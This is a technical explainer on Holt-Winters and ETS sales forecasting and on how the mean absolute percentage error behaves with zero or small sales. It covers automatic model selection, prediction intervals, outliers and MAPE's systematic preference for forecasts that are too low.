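The level, trend and seasonal factors then update as before, using Holt's form of the seasonal update. The two error types give the same forecasts if the weights are the same, but they imply different uncertainty. If ε has a standard deviation of 10% in the multiplicative model, a forecast of 150 for a busy quarter has a standard deviation of 15 units, and a forecast of 90 for a quiet quarter has a standard deviation of 9. With additive errors, both quarters would have the same standard deviation. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, in *7.6 Estimation and model selection*, normally leave out the three models that combine additive errors with multiplicative seasonal factors, including ETS(A,A,M), because they can be numerically unstable.

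A statistical model also has a likelihood, which measures how probable the observed sales are under that model. Software picks the weights and starting values that maximise it. With additive errors this is the same as minimising the squared one-period errors, so little changes for Holt-Winters itself. The gain is that a program can compare different models on one series. It cannot simply choose the highest likelihood, because extra seasonal factors always help a model fit the past. The usual criterion, AICc, adds a penalty for each estimated number, and the lowest score wins:

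AICc = −2 log(likelihood) + 2k + 2k(k + 1) ÷ (n − k − 1)

Here n is the number of sales figures and k the number of quantities estimated. (The textbook section above prints the last term without its first 2, which halves that part of the penalty.)

### Automatic selection and short histories

When a study lists "ETS" among its methods, a program usually chose the model this way, and that model may have no trend or season. Infor's planning software, for example, tries 18 combinations and keeps the one with the lowest AIC, which omits the last term. Only four of the 18 are ordinary Holt-Winters, and Infor acknowledges that the selection can favor simpler models.

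The AICc penalty for Holt-Winters is very large on short series. Monthly Holt-Winters has 17 estimated parameters (three weights, 13 starting values and the error variance), while a model with only a level has 3. With six years of data, the penalties are about 45 and 6. With two years, they are about 136 and 7, and hardly any seasonal pattern improves the fit enough to offset that difference.

One test in R Project's *test ets* (2026), a file of software checks, fits automatic ETS to 24 months of British deaths from lung disease, which peak every winter. The expected model has a level of 2,134 and an α of about 1, which makes it the naive forecast.

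Automatic ETS can miss the seasonality in a short sales history. In *Augmented Winter's method for forecasting under asynchronous seasonalities*, Karabağ and Fadıloğlu (2020) fitted it to two years of monthly sales of a Turkish beer that sells best in summer. The fitted model had a level of about 4 million and an α of 0.0001, so it forecast almost the same figure for each of the next 48 months. Automatic ETS also failed on two years of monthly data in a 2026 simulation. Beating "ETS" on such short histories therefore doesn't show that a method can beat Holt-Winters.

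Forecasters can avoid this by telling the software which model to fit. They still need at least two full years of data, because a rise from January to December in a single year could be growth or seasonality. For newer products, firms can borrow seasonal factors from a group of similar products. Another option is to start every factor at 1 and let the model update them at the rate set by γ, which gave Chatfield a slightly smaller error on a series with weak seasonality. Fitting a seasonal model to non-seasonal data is the opposite mistake, and it more than doubled the average squared error on Chatfield's series of government bond yields.

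Automatic selection is not reliably better on longer series either. In Gardner's comparison on the 1,001 competition series, choosing a model for each series by AIC gave an average MAPE of 17.6%, compared with 16.2% when the damped trend was used for all of them. On monthly series from a later competition, the two approaches were about equally accurate.

### Prediction intervals

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the actual value with a stated probability, such as 90%. Firms use it to decide how much spare stock to hold. ETS models produce intervals directly, but Goodwin notes that they are usually too narrow. The calculation treats the model, weights and starting values as known, although all of them are estimates.

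Goodwin describes a remedy by Bermúdez and colleagues, who assigned probability distributions to the weights and starting values. On the 3,003 series of the M3 forecasting competition, their 90% prediction intervals contained 91% of the actuals for monthly series and 88% for quarterly ones. Bermúdez and colleagues did not run other methods for comparison. A simpler approach is to build the intervals from the size of past errors at each forecast horizon.

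Stock control requires an estimate of the uncertainty in total sales until the next delivery. A common shortcut multiplies the standard deviation of the one-period error by the square root of the number of periods, which assumes that the errors are independent. But if the estimated level is too low this month, it will probably be too low next month. For simple smoothing with an α of 0.2 and a six-month wait, the standard deviation is 3.8 times the one-month figure by the formula that Gardner gives, but only 2.4 times by the shortcut. A firm that relied on the shortcut would therefore run out of stock more often than planned.

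### Unusual sales and promotions

Holt-Winters carries part of every forecast error into later forecasts, even when the error has a known, temporary cause. Suppose a product has a level of 100, no trend and a March factor of 1.0, and a promotion doubles its March sales to 200. With an α of 0.2 and a γ of 0.3, the level rises to 120 and the March factor to 1.2. April's forecast is now 20% too high, and the next March's forecast will include part of the promotion's effect even if the promotion isn't repeated. Unusual sales can also distort the choice of smoothing weights.

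One remedy, which Goodwin explains, is a method by Gelper, Fried and Croux that limits how far any sales figure can be from its forecast. If forecast errors normally have a standard deviation of 30 units, the limit might be 60. When the forecast is 400 and actual sales are 700, the method replaces the 700 with 460 before updating. On simulated and real data with outliers, this was more accurate than ordinary Holt-Winters, and it also did well on data without them. However, the method cannot at first distinguish a lasting jump in sales from a one-month outlier, so it adjusts to the jump more slowly.

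Cleaning also removes information about promotions that the firm plans to repeat. Gardner describes a version with an extra factor for recurring events, which works much like a seasonal factor. For a one-off event, a forecaster can add an adjustment inside the forecast equation and let the updates run normally. If the event goes roughly as planned, this is more accurate than correcting the finished forecast. Some jumps can't be handled in either way. Chatfield refused to forecast a series of new insurance policies that had jumped during a sales drive, because he thought informed guesswork would do better.

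When a product runs out of stock, recorded sales are lower than demand. Bell's solution, also described in Gardner's review, replaces the sales figure with the average demand expected when demand is at least as large as the available stock. In simulations, it worked well as long as the product ran out in no more than half of the periods.

### Overlapping seasons and moving holidays

Winters's method has only one seasonal cycle, but hourly sales in a shop can follow daily, weekly and yearly cycles. Taylor extended the method by adding a set of seasonal factors, with its own equation and weight, for each extra cycle. He tested it on half-hourly electricity demand, and Goodwin reports that the version with three cycles beat those with fewer and matched a more complex statistical model.

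Holidays that move through the calendar are harder to model, because a seasonal factor belongs to a fixed month. Ramadan starts about 11 days earlier each year, so a factor estimated from low beer sales in one August will be partly wrong the next. Karabağ and Fadıloğlu added two factors, estimated at 0.32 for Ramadan days and 1.06 for all other days, and multiplied each forecast by their average, weighted by the number of days of each kind in the month. A 30-day month with 10 days of Ramadan gets a factor of (10 × 0.32 + 20 × 1.06) ÷ 30 = 0.81.

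Over four test years, the average absolute error was 6.6 million with ordinary Holt-Winters and 0.9 million with the new version. Ramadan cannot explain most of that difference. The brewer relaunched the beer at the start of the test period, and sales rose sharply. The ordinary version had an α and β of 0, chosen on the two years before the relaunch, so its level could not adjust to the higher sales. The new version had an α of 0.25. The comparison also appears to have used the additive form of Holt-Winters, since February's fitted seasonal factor was −485,325, although the equations in the paper are multiplicative. The approach is sensible, but this test on one product is weak evidence of how much it improves forecasts.

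### Sales near zero

The multiplicative version divides by the seasonal factor and by the level, so it breaks down when either is close to zero. For example, if Christmas cards have a level of 100 and a July factor of 0.02, the forecast for July is two packs. If customers buy five, seasonally adjusted sales are 5 ÷ 0.02 = 250. With an α of 0.2, the level rises from 100 to 130, and the December forecast rises by 30% because of three extra packs in July. If the factor reaches zero, the division is impossible.

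The additive version avoids the division but can forecast negative sales. A level of 10 and a seasonal difference of −12 give a forecast of −2. *Exponential smoothing and non-negative data* examines this problem in the ETS models, whose intervals can extend below zero even when the forecast is positive. Setting negative forecasts to zero is a crude but common fix. Taking logarithms keeps forecasts positive but doesn't work for periods with zero sales, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

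For products with no sales in many periods, Croston's method is usually better than Holt-Winters. Its forecasts are slightly too high, and a later correction multiplies them by 1 − α/2. Gardner describes a test by Eaves and Kingsman on 11,203 Royal Air Force spare parts. Extended to the whole inventory, their results implied that simple smoothing would need £285 million (13.6%) more stock than the corrected method.

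### Prices and other outside information

Holt-Winters doesn't use prices, so its forecast stays the same when a shop plans a 20% price cut. The forecast adjusts only after the extra sales appear in the data.

This matters most when outside influences explain much of the variation. Gardner cites a study in which forecasting short-term water and gas demand required complex models with several outside variables. In another, on calls to telemarketing centres, ARIMA models with terms for special events outperformed Holt-Winters.

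ETS models can include such variables, and *Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing*, a standard book on these models, has a chapter on how to do it. The forecaster then needs future values of each variable. A firm knows its own planned prices, but it has to forecast the weather or a competitor's prices, and errors in those forecasts add to the error in the sales forecast.

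## How mean absolute percentage error is computed, and what zero and small sales do to it

To calculate MAPE, a forecaster divides the size of each error by the actual for the same period, then averages the results:

MAPE = (100% ÷ n) × (|y₁ − ŷ₁| ÷ y₁ + … + |yₙ − ŷₙ| ÷ yₙ)

Here n is the number of forecasts, and the vertical bars mean that the sign of the error is ignored. Take a product that sells well in January and February and hardly at all in March:

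| Month | Forecast | Actual | Size of error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 110 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| February | 90 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| March | 6 | 2 | 4 | 200% |

MAPE is (10 + 10 + 200) ÷ 3 = 73.3%, but the absolute errors add up to only 24 units, which is 11.9% of the 202 units sold. March accounts for 1% of the sales, 17% of the error in units and 91% of the MAPE.

The chapter *Error measures* explains this by writing the formula another way:

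MAPE = (100% ÷ n) × the sum of (1 ÷ yₜ) × |yₜ − ŷₜ|

MAPE is therefore an average of the absolute errors, each weighted by one over the actual. An error of one unit counts 50 times as much in March as in January. Lowering the March forecast from 6 to 5 would cut MAPE by 16.7 percentage points, while lowering the January forecast from 110 to 109 would cut it by 0.3. These weights also favor forecasts that are too low.

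### Averaging over periods and products

Studies of many products usually calculate MAPE for each product and then average the results, so each product counts equally. This can reverse the ranking of methods by mean absolute error. In the first section's example of a fast seller and a slow seller, method B had the lower average error in units. But its percentage errors are 4% and 100%, which average 52%, while method A's are 5% and 50%, which average 27.5%.

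The order of averaging matters when products have different numbers of forecasts. Suppose one product has 18 test months with an average error of 10%, and a newer one has 6 months with an average error of 50%. Averaging the two products' errors gives 30%, but averaging the errors for all 24 months gives 20%. Hewamalage and colleagues note that researchers can summarise over the horizon first or over the series first, and can use a mean for one and a median for the other. Two published MAPEs are hard to compare unless readers know how each was averaged.

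Forecasters sometimes want to give every item equal weight. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error Has Served Its Duty and Should Now Retire*, a blog post by the supply-chain software company Blue Yonder, gives the example of forecasting national income to set policies for countries of every size. One model is 3% off for the United States and 200% off for Tuvalu. Another is 4% off for the United States and 10% off for Tuvalu. The second model is about $250 billion worse on the American economy and only $125 million better on Tuvalu's, but it is the better choice if each country matters equally, and it has the lower MAPE. A shop is in a different position, because losing 5% of sales on its best seller costs far more than losing 5% on a marginal product.

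### Why firms use it, and which data it suits

Percentages have no units, so a firm can average the errors of a product sold by the litre and one sold by the dozen. A manager can also understand that forecasts are "12% off on average" without further explanation, and Tichy (2023), in *Time to Retire the MAPE*, attributes the measure's survival largely to this. Blue Yonder reports that a 2018 survey by the research firm Gartner found MAPE to be the most popular measure of forecasts in sales and operations planning, but this evidence is second-hand and eight years old.

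Researchers have used MAPE heavily too. Hyndman and Koehler (2006) reported in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* that most textbooks recommended it. It was also the primary measure in the 1982 competition that supplied Gardner and McKenzie's 1,001 series.

A percentage error makes sense only if zero means "none". Kolassa's *Shortcomings of the MAPE* gives temperature as a counterexample. If the forecast is 11°C and the actual is 10°C, the error is 10%, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 51.8 and 50, and the error is 3.6%. Sales have a true zero, so percentage errors make sense for them. They don't make sense for month-to-month changes in sales, because these can be negative and can be close to zero even for a product with very large sales. Hewamalage and colleagues regularly find papers that apply MAPE to series with values between −1 and 1, apparently because researchers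 take it for a general-purpose error measure.

### Sales close to zero

The same error of 4 units produces very different percentages as sales fall:

| Actual | Percentage error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 2 | 200% |
| 1 | 400% |
| 0.1 | 4,000% |
| 0 | undefined |

Sales of 0.1 are possible for goods sold by weight. When actual sales are zero, the percentage error is undefined because it requires dividing by zero. Many programs return infinity, and one infinite error makes the whole average infinite. If the forecast is also zero, the calculation is zero divided by zero, which is undefined even though the forecast was perfect.

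Even without zeros, one month of very small sales can decide which method has the lower MAPE. Suppose a method is 5% off in 23 of 24 test months. In the remaining month the product is in stock for only one day and sells 1 unit against a forecast of 50. The error for that month is 4,900%, and MAPE is 209%. A second method that is equally accurate in the other 23 months but happens to forecast 40 units for the bad month has a MAPE of 167%. The second method appears much better, although neither could have predicted the stockout.

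### Slow sellers and the best possible forecast

Slow sellers have large percentage errors even when the forecast can't be improved. If customers arrive independently and at a steady average rate, daily sales follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. A product that sells 10 a day on average has a standard deviation of 3.2, or 32% of average sales. At 100 a day the standard deviation is 10, or 10%, and at 10,000 a day it is 100, or 1%.

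Blue Yonder simulated products that sell an average of 10 and 100 a day, and scored a forecast equal to each product's true average, the best possible estimate of expected sales. The forecast's MAPE was 31% for the slower seller and 8% for the faster one. With moderate extra uncertainty, which is more realistic, the scores rose to 73% and 49%.

The MAPE of 31% is higher than the average error in units, which is 25% of average sales, because errors on days with low sales count for more. In the Poisson case, days with sales below 10 make up 46% of all days and contribute 71% of the MAPE.

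A MAPE of 31% can therefore be the best achievable for one product and very poor for another. It can also be both for the same product, depending on whether sales are forecast by day or by month. A shop that sells 10 units a day sells about 300 a month, and a forecast that uses the exact average then has a monthly MAPE of about 5%.

Blue Yonder's example of three grocery forecasts shows how this can mislead a planner:

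| Product | Forecast | Actual | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 7.2 | 9 | 20% |
| Bottled water | 91.8 | 108 | 15% |
| Canned tuna | 1.9 | 1 | 90% |

The water forecast is the most likely of the three to be wrong, although it has the smallest percentage error. It missed by 16 bottles, about 1.7 standard deviations if sales are Poisson. A planner who went by the percentages would fix the tuna forecast first, but it missed by less than one can, about 0.7 standard deviations.

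### Three series that defeated most measures

Hyndman and Koehler tested common accuracy measures on three real series: N0472 from the M3 forecasting competition; monthly log returns on Disney shares, which include negative values and exact zeros; and monthly sales of a lubricant sold in large containers, which also include zeros. They forecast each series with four simple methods: the average of all past values, the naive forecast, simple exponential smoothing and Holt's trend method. They scored the methods on one-period forecasts within the fitting data and on forecasts of a test period.

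Many of the scores were infinite or undefined. The zeros in the Disney and lubricant series made percentage errors impossible to calculate. N0472 caused failures in several measures that divide each error by the naive forecast's error for the same period instead of by the actual value. When a series has the same value two periods running, the naive forecast's error is zero and the division fails. Hyndman and Koehler point out that this happens very often in real data. They also note that sMAPE, which divides by the average of the actual and the forecast, can be negative, although it is supposed to be an average of absolute errors.

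Of the measures in their tables, only the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) worked on all three series. They were proposing MASE in the same paper, so they had a reason to choose series on which its rivals fail. The Disney series is also a somewhat unfair test of MAPE, since a share return is already a percentage change and few people would want a percentage error of it. The lubricant series is the most relevant to sales forecasting, and it is not unusual for a bulky product to sell in some months and not in others.

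### Patches for zero sales

Forecasters who want to keep MAPE can handle zeros in several ways. To compare them, suppose the product in the opening example sold nothing in March instead of 2 units. One set of forecasts has 6 units for March and the other has 600. January and February are unchanged.

| Patch | March forecast of 6 | March forecast of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave March out | 10% | 10% |
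| Count March as a 100% error | 40% | 40% |
| Divide by 1 instead of 0 | 207% | 20,007% |
| Divide by 0.1 instead of 0 | 2,007% | 200,007% |
| Cap every error at 200% | 73% | 73% |
| Use the median error | 10% | 10% |
| Use the arctangent version (MAAPE) | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Only dividing by a small constant gives the sensible forecast a different score from the absurd one, and that score depends almost entirely on the size of the constant.

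Some forecasting software automatically leaves out periods with zero sales when computing MAPE, so Kolassa advises users to check what theirs does. A firm that makes 600 units and sells none has a serious problem, but this version of MAPE doesn't count that period.

Leaving out days without sales also changes which forecast has the lowest MAPE. Blue Yonder imagined a shop where apples sell once every 100 days. Nearly every day left in the calculation has a sale of exactly one, so the correct average of 0.01 a day has a MAPE of 99%, while a forecast of 1 a day has a MAPE of 0.25%. A shop that ordered according to the second forecast would buy about 100 apples for each one it sold. For products that sell 10 or 100 a day, the forecast with the lowest MAPE is instead too low. Kolassa (2023), in *How We Deal with Zero Actuals Has a Huge Impact*, a commentary on Tichy's article, argues that the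 treatment of zeros strongly affects both the score and the forecast that minimises it.

Counting each case of zero sales as a 100% error is little better. Blue Yonder points out that forecasts of 1.7 and 17,000 would then get the same score.

**Dividing by a small constant.** When dividing, the forecaster replaces any actual below a threshold with the threshold. sktime's *mean absolute percentage error*, a manual page for a Python forecasting library, warns that the function returns a large value instead of infinity when the denominator is close to zero. With a very small constant, the periods with zero sales outweigh all the others, and the measure mostly ranks methods by how much they forecast for those periods. A threshold of 1 is the mildest choice for products sold in whole units, because it treats a month with no sales like a month with one sale. That reasoning doesn't apply to products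 recorded in tonnes or thousands of dollars. Hewamalage and colleagues raise this objection to a related measure, arguing that a threshold of 0.5 can't suit both a series that reaches 1,000 and one that stays between 0 and 1.

**Capping** replaces any percentage error above a limit with the limit. Hewamalage and colleagues trace the idea to *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992). Capping stops one unusual month from deciding a comparison, which is useful when the month really is unusual. But it gives the same score to all forecasts with errors above the limit, even if some are much better than others. With a limit of 200% and sales of 2 units, every forecast of 6 or more gets the same score. The limit is also arbitrary, and the capped average is neither the mean nor the median of the original errors.

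The median absolute percentage error is the middle error when all the errors are put in order. Armstrong and Collopy recommended it for comparing methods across series. It can stay finite when some errors are infinite, because those errors rank last. But if more than half of the periods have no sales, the median is infinite for any forecast above zero, so it fails on the products that most need an alternative to the mean.

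The median is also unaffected by how large the worst errors are. A method with errors of 10%, 10% and 200% has a lower median than one with errors of 11% in every period. This is probably why damping the trend improved the median so little in Gardner and McKenzie's 1985 test.

**The arctangent version.** Kim and Kim (2016), in *A new metric of absolute percentage error for intermittent demand forecasts*, proposed the mean arctangent absolute percentage error, or MAAPE:

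MAAPE = (1 ÷ n) × the sum of arctan(|yₜ − ŷₜ| ÷ yₜ)

In a right-angled triangle whose base is the actual value and whose height is the size of the error, the ordinary percentage error is the slope of the long side. MAAPE uses the angle of that slope instead. As the actual value approaches zero, the slope grows without limit, but the angle never exceeds a right angle, which is 1.571 radians. The two measures are almost the same for small errors, so a 10% error gives 0.0997. A 100% error gives 0.785 and a 200% error gives 1.107.

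When sales are zero, mean arctangent absolute percentage error (MAAPE) gives every positive forecast an error of 1.571, whether the forecast is 1 unit or 1,000. If all the methods forecast positive sales, a zero period adds the same amount to each method's total and doesn't change their ranking. PerMetrics' *MAAPE*, a software library's manual page, is therefore too generous in calling the measure the ultimate metric for intermittent demand. NumXL's *MAAPE* notes that the error is undefined when the actual and the forecast are both zero, which can happen often in intermittent series. If a program treats that case as a perfect score, a forecast of 0 gets an error of 0, while a forecast of 0.01 gets 1.571.

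MAAPE is also harder to explain. Hewamalage and colleagues say it keeps the intuitive meaning of a percentage, but this is true only for small errors. According to PerMetrics, a score of 0.85 does not translate into a clear business percentage.

### What forecasting papers did in 2026

Recent papers on retail and pharmaceutical sales handle zero and small sales in different ways. *A Predict-then-Correct Loop* (Lei, Ma and Jackson, 2026) keeps MAPE but divides by a small positive constant whenever sales fall below that constant. It uses daily sales of 6,875 products in three Walmart stores to compare several methods with a reference forecast from LightGBM, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. The table shows how much better (+) or worse (−) two of those methods were than LightGBM on products with erratic and intermittent sales.

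| Method | MAPE | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| ETS | −14.2% | +3.8% |
| N-BEATS, a neural network | −26.9% | +5.2% |

Three other methods also did worse on MAPE and better on mean absolute error. Lei and colleagues attribute N-BEATS's poor MAPE to overfitting, or learning random noise in the sparse sales data. That explanation doesn't fit well with N-BEATS's lower error in units. The denominator is a more likely cause. On days without sales, the percentage error is the forecast divided by the constant, so a slightly higher forecast on those days is enough to make a method's MAPE worse.

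Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy-Preserving Stability Regularization for Large-Scale Retail Demand Forecasting*, dropped MAPE for Walmart data from the same source because so many sales figures are zero or close to it. They reported the weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) instead, which is total error as a share of total sales. It was about 70% for their most accurate method. That sounds dreadful, but their figures imply average sales of about 1.4 units per product per day, and at that rate even a perfect estimate of a Poisson product's average sales would have a WAPE of about 70%. (Their products sell at many different rates, so this does not show that the forecasts were close to perfect.)

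The zero problem also affects another measure in the same paper. Li and colleagues wanted forecasts that don't change much from day to day, and they scored this by dividing each product's average daily change in the forecast by its average sales plus 0.000001. The average change was about 0.2 units, so a typical product should score well below 1, but the average score was about 380. Products with no sales in the test period probably explain this. A daily change of 0.1 units would give such a product a score of 100,000, and four of them in a thousand would raise the average by 400. Li and colleagues report that their method improved this score by 40% to 46%, against about 7% for the plain average change. They treat the score as a relative measure only, but even the relative improvement may come from a few products that sold nothing.

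In *Phorecaster 365*, Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) design a forecasting system for medicines and explain how firms should test it. They consider MAPE unsuitable when actual values are zero or near zero. When a measure's denominator is undefined, they want the tester to report which products and periods are affected instead of quietly substituting a constant. They still report a MAPE of about 10% for their early experiments, which used artificial data for 30 product-region combinations. The lowest daily sales figure in that data was 16 units, so the problems with zeros could not arise.

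## Why mean absolute percentage error favours forecasts that are too low

MAPE can favour forecasts that are too low even when every month with zero or tiny sales is left out. On a product that sells hundreds of units a month, a method that forecasts 20% below expected sales can have a lower MAPE than a method that is right on average. Forecasters call this the asymmetry of MAPE and have argued about it for forty years, partly because they use "asymmetry" for three different claims, one of which is false.

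### Three claims about asymmetry

For a given actual value, forecasts that are too high and too low by the same amount have the same percentage error. If a product sells 100 units, forecasts of 50 and 150 both have an error of 50%.

Swapping the forecast and the actual changes the percentage error. A forecast of 150 against sales of 100 has an error of 50%, while a forecast of 100 against sales of 150 has an error of 33%, although both miss by 50 units. The error of a forecast that is too low also can't sensibly exceed 100%, because the lowest sensible sales forecast is zero, but there is no limit on the error of a forecast that is too high. For example, a forecast of 1,000 against sales of 100 has an error of 900%.

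*Errors on percentage errors*, a post on Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, traces the argument to Armstrong, who wrote in 1985 that MAPE has "a bias favoring estimates that are below the actual values". In *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong and Collopy gave the example of the 100% limit on the error of a forecast that is too low, and in 1993 Makridakis used the example of swapping 100 and 150 as forecast and actual value. Hyndman admits that he and Koehler got the direction wrong in their 2006 paper, where they wrote that MAPE penalises positive errors, meaning forecasts that are too low, more heavily. He retold this history in 2025 in an article, also titled *Errors on Percentage Errors*, for a special feature in the practitioners' journal Foresight.

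### The objection, and why it fails

Goodwin and Lawton objected in 1999 that MAPE is symmetric, since errors of 10 units above and below an actual of 100 both count as 10%. A blog post by the consultancy STATWORX argues further that swapping the forecast and the actual proves nothing, since the percentage changes only because the actual does. It also argues that the 100% limit means only that larger errors on the low side are impossible, not that MAPE gives those errors too little weight.

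For a given sales figure, forecasts that are too high or too low by the same amount have the same percentage error. But a forecaster has to choose the forecast before knowing sales, and the same miss gives a larger percentage error when sales turn out low. Suppose the forecast is 100 and sales could be 50 or 150. The miss is 50 units either way, but the error is 100% if sales are 50 and 33% if they are 150. The forecaster can reduce the larger error only by lowering the forecast.

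A forecast of zero for every period always has a MAPE of exactly 100%. On an erratic product, a sensible forecast can easily have a higher MAPE, so a manager who chose by MAPE would prefer the forecast of zero.

### The forecast with the lowest expected MAPE

Take the product that is equally likely to sell 50 or 150 units. Its expected sales, the average over the two possibilities, are 100.

| Forecast | Error if sales are 50 | Error if sales are 150 | Average |
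|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| 50 | 0% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 100 | 100% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 150 | 200% | 0% | 100% |

Suppose a product is equally likely to sell 50 or 150 units. A forecast of 50 gives the lowest mean absolute percentage error, half that of the correct average, 100. Even a forecast of 25, which is below anything the product can sell, does as well as 100. The average error in units does not favour low forecasts in this way, because it is 50 for every forecast from 50 to 150.

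Kolassa recommends using a fair die to teach why MAPE favours low forecasts, since an audience can roll it and check. The average roll is 3.5, but the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is 2. Its expected MAPE is 51.7%, compared with 71.0% for a forecast of 3.5.

The general rule follows from the formula in the previous section, which treats MAPE as a weighted average of errors in units. If p(y) is the probability that sales are y, and F is the forecast, then

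expected MAPE = the sum over all y of p(y) × (|y − F| ÷ y) = the sum over all y of (p(y) ÷ y) × |y − F|

The last expression is an average absolute error that weights each possible sales figure y by p(y) ÷ y instead of its probability p(y). Raising the forecast by one unit adds one unit of error for every sales figure below it and removes one for every figure above it. This lowers the weighted error as long as the figures above the forecast have more total weight than those below. The forecast that minimises the expression is therefore the median of the reweighted distribution, the point that splits the total weight in half.

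For the die, the weights are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6. A roll of 1 has 41% of the total weight, and rolls of 1 and 2 together have 61%, so the halfway point is at 2. For the product that sells 50 or 150, 50 has 75% of the weight, so the best forecast is 50.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) proves the result for all positive quantities, as a special case of a theorem about weighted error measures. Dividing by y gives more weight to low sales, so the best forecast for MAPE is never above the ordinary median. Sales distributions usually have a long upper tail, which puts the median below the mean, so the best forecast for MAPE is usually below the mean too.

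The lognormal distribution, a common model for such sales, gives an exact answer. Sales are lognormal if their logarithm follows a normal distribution, with mean μ (mu) and standard deviation σ (sigma). Dividing by y shifts the bell curve of the logarithm down by σ² and leaves its width unchanged. The three candidate forecasts are then

- mean: exp(μ + σ²/2)
- median: exp(μ)
- best for MAPE: exp(μ − σ²)

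If sales are lognormally distributed, the best forecast for MAPE is exp(−1.5σ²) times the mean. At a σ of 0.5 it is 31% below the mean, or 69 units for a product with expected sales of 100. Kolassa's example has a σ of 1, where the mean is 4.5, the median 2.7 and the best forecast for MAPE only 1.0. Rostami-Tabar (2026), in *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, draws the same three forecasts on one chart to show that a forecaster who knew the true distribution would still have to choose among them.

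Product forecasts chosen to minimise MAPE also fail to add up to the total forecast that minimises it. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives the example of two products whose sales are independent and follow the same skewed distribution, with an average of 2. The best forecast for MAPE is 0.69 for each product, or 1.39 for the pair. The best forecast for their combined sales is 2.67, nearly twice as much. Both are below the expected combined sales of 4. A firm that used MAPE to score both its product forecasts and its total forecast would therefore reward forecasts that are inconsistent with each other.

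### What this does to Holt-Winters as a baseline

Software usually fits Holt-Winters by minimising squared error. The mean has the smallest expected squared error, so Holt-Winters in effect forecasts expected sales. Firms normally want this, but it puts the method at a disadvantage when forecasts are scored by MAPE.

The next table shows how large the disadvantage is for a product with lognormal sales, expected sales of 100 and a σ of 0.3. This σ means that sales are typically about 30% away from a good forecast.

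| Forecast | Average bias | Expected MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 20% too high | 38.1% |
| 100 | none | 26.1% |
| 87 | 13% too low | 23.6% |
| 80 | 20% too low | 24.5% |
| 75 | 25% too low | 26.2% |

A method can forecast nearly 25% too low and still have the same mean absolute percentage error as an unbiased one. A method that forecasts 20% too high scores far worse than one that forecasts 20% too low, although both are equally wrong on average.

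A rival method can therefore beat Holt-Winters on MAPE even if its forecasts are less informative about future sales. Suppose sales are lognormally distributed given the information each method uses, with a σ of 0.5 for Holt-Winters and 0.65 for the rival. If Holt-Winters forecasts the mean, its expected MAPE is 50.5%. If the rival forecasts below the mean by the amount that minimises its expected MAPE, it scores 48.4%.

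A rival method can produce low forecasts without anyone intending it. A forecaster who takes logarithms of sales, fits the additive version of Holt-Winters and converts the forecasts back without a correction gets roughly the median instead of the mean. Many neural networks also produce medians. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) tested one of them, Google's pretrained forecasting model TimesFM-3, whose point forecast is the median of its predicted distribution. When sales are skewed to the right, the median is below the mean, which gives such a model an advantage over Holt-Winters on MAPE that is unrelated to finding patterns.

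The same effect may have helped the damped trend in Gardner and McKenzie's 1985 comparison, which they scored by MAPE, because damping lowers the long-range forecasts on a growing series. Straight-line trends do overshoot, so much of the damped trend's gain is probably real, but MAPE would also have favoured its lower forecasts if the two methods had missed by similar amounts in units.

Holt-Winters can gain from the bias too. Multiplying every forecast in the table's example by 0.87 would cut its MAPE from 26.1% to 23.6% without any new information about sales. Park and Shin (2006), in *A Shrinked Forecast in Stationary Processes Favouring Percentage Error*, tested this kind of adjustment on ARMA models, the form of ARIMA for series with a stable average. They multiplied the usual forecast by a factor that depends on how variable the next value is relative to its mean. The factor was designed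 for squared percentage errors, but it also lowered MAPE in simulations and in one real-data example. They did not test Holt-Winters, but the argument does not depend on how a method arrives at the mean.

### Evidence that MAPE picks low forecasts

Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation*, found that choosing among competing methods by MAPE systematically selects those whose predictions are too low, and remarked that few practitioners know this. In his simulations, where the scatter of the data grew with their level, as it does for many sales series, MAPE was far worse at picking the right model than his proposed replacement, the logarithm of forecast divided by actual.

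The simulations multiply each value by a random error, and the logarithm suits errors of that kind. They are therefore better evidence against MAPE than for the replacement. The finding that MAPE favours low forecasts doesn't depend on multiplicative errors, as the die example shows.

Gneiting's simulation is more extreme. Three forecasters predict a volatile daily asset value that averages about 1. The "statistician" knows the process that generates the data and forecasts the true mean for each day. The "optimist" always forecasts 5, and the "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the statistician's average percentage error was about 18 times the pessimist's. Squared error ranked them sensibly, with 5.07 for the statistician and 7.61 for the pessimist. Sales data rarely behave this badly, because Gneiting's values often come very close to zero. The example does show that perfect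 knowledge of the process is no protection. (The pessimist also won narrowly on plain absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, since the median of these values is well below their mean.)

*Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* reports similar evidence from real forecasts, comparing ways of combining several analysts' stock price forecasts into one. Combinations that always come out below the mean or median of the analysts' forecasts generally scored better on percentage errors. When the measure divided by the forecast instead of the actual, the high combinations ranked better. These are stock prices rather than sales, but the effect is more notable because it appeared even though stock prices stay well away from zero over the forecast period.

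R-bloggers' *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019) argues that the error measure used in the test period matters, because choosing the method with the lowest score favours whichever forecasts lie closest to that measure's own best forecast. Running ten methods and keeping the one with the lowest MAPE therefore introduces the bias even if none of them was fitted by MAPE. Some forecasters accept that each measure has its own best forecast but think this matters only when fitting a model.

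The same applies to people whose employers judge them by MAPE. Gneiting collects three surveys of businesses, published between 1995 and 2007, in which 44% to 52% of respondents used absolute percentage errors. Rostami-Tabar points out that forecasting low might earn a planner a better score, and perhaps a better bonus, while leaving the firm with forecasts too cautious for its decisions.

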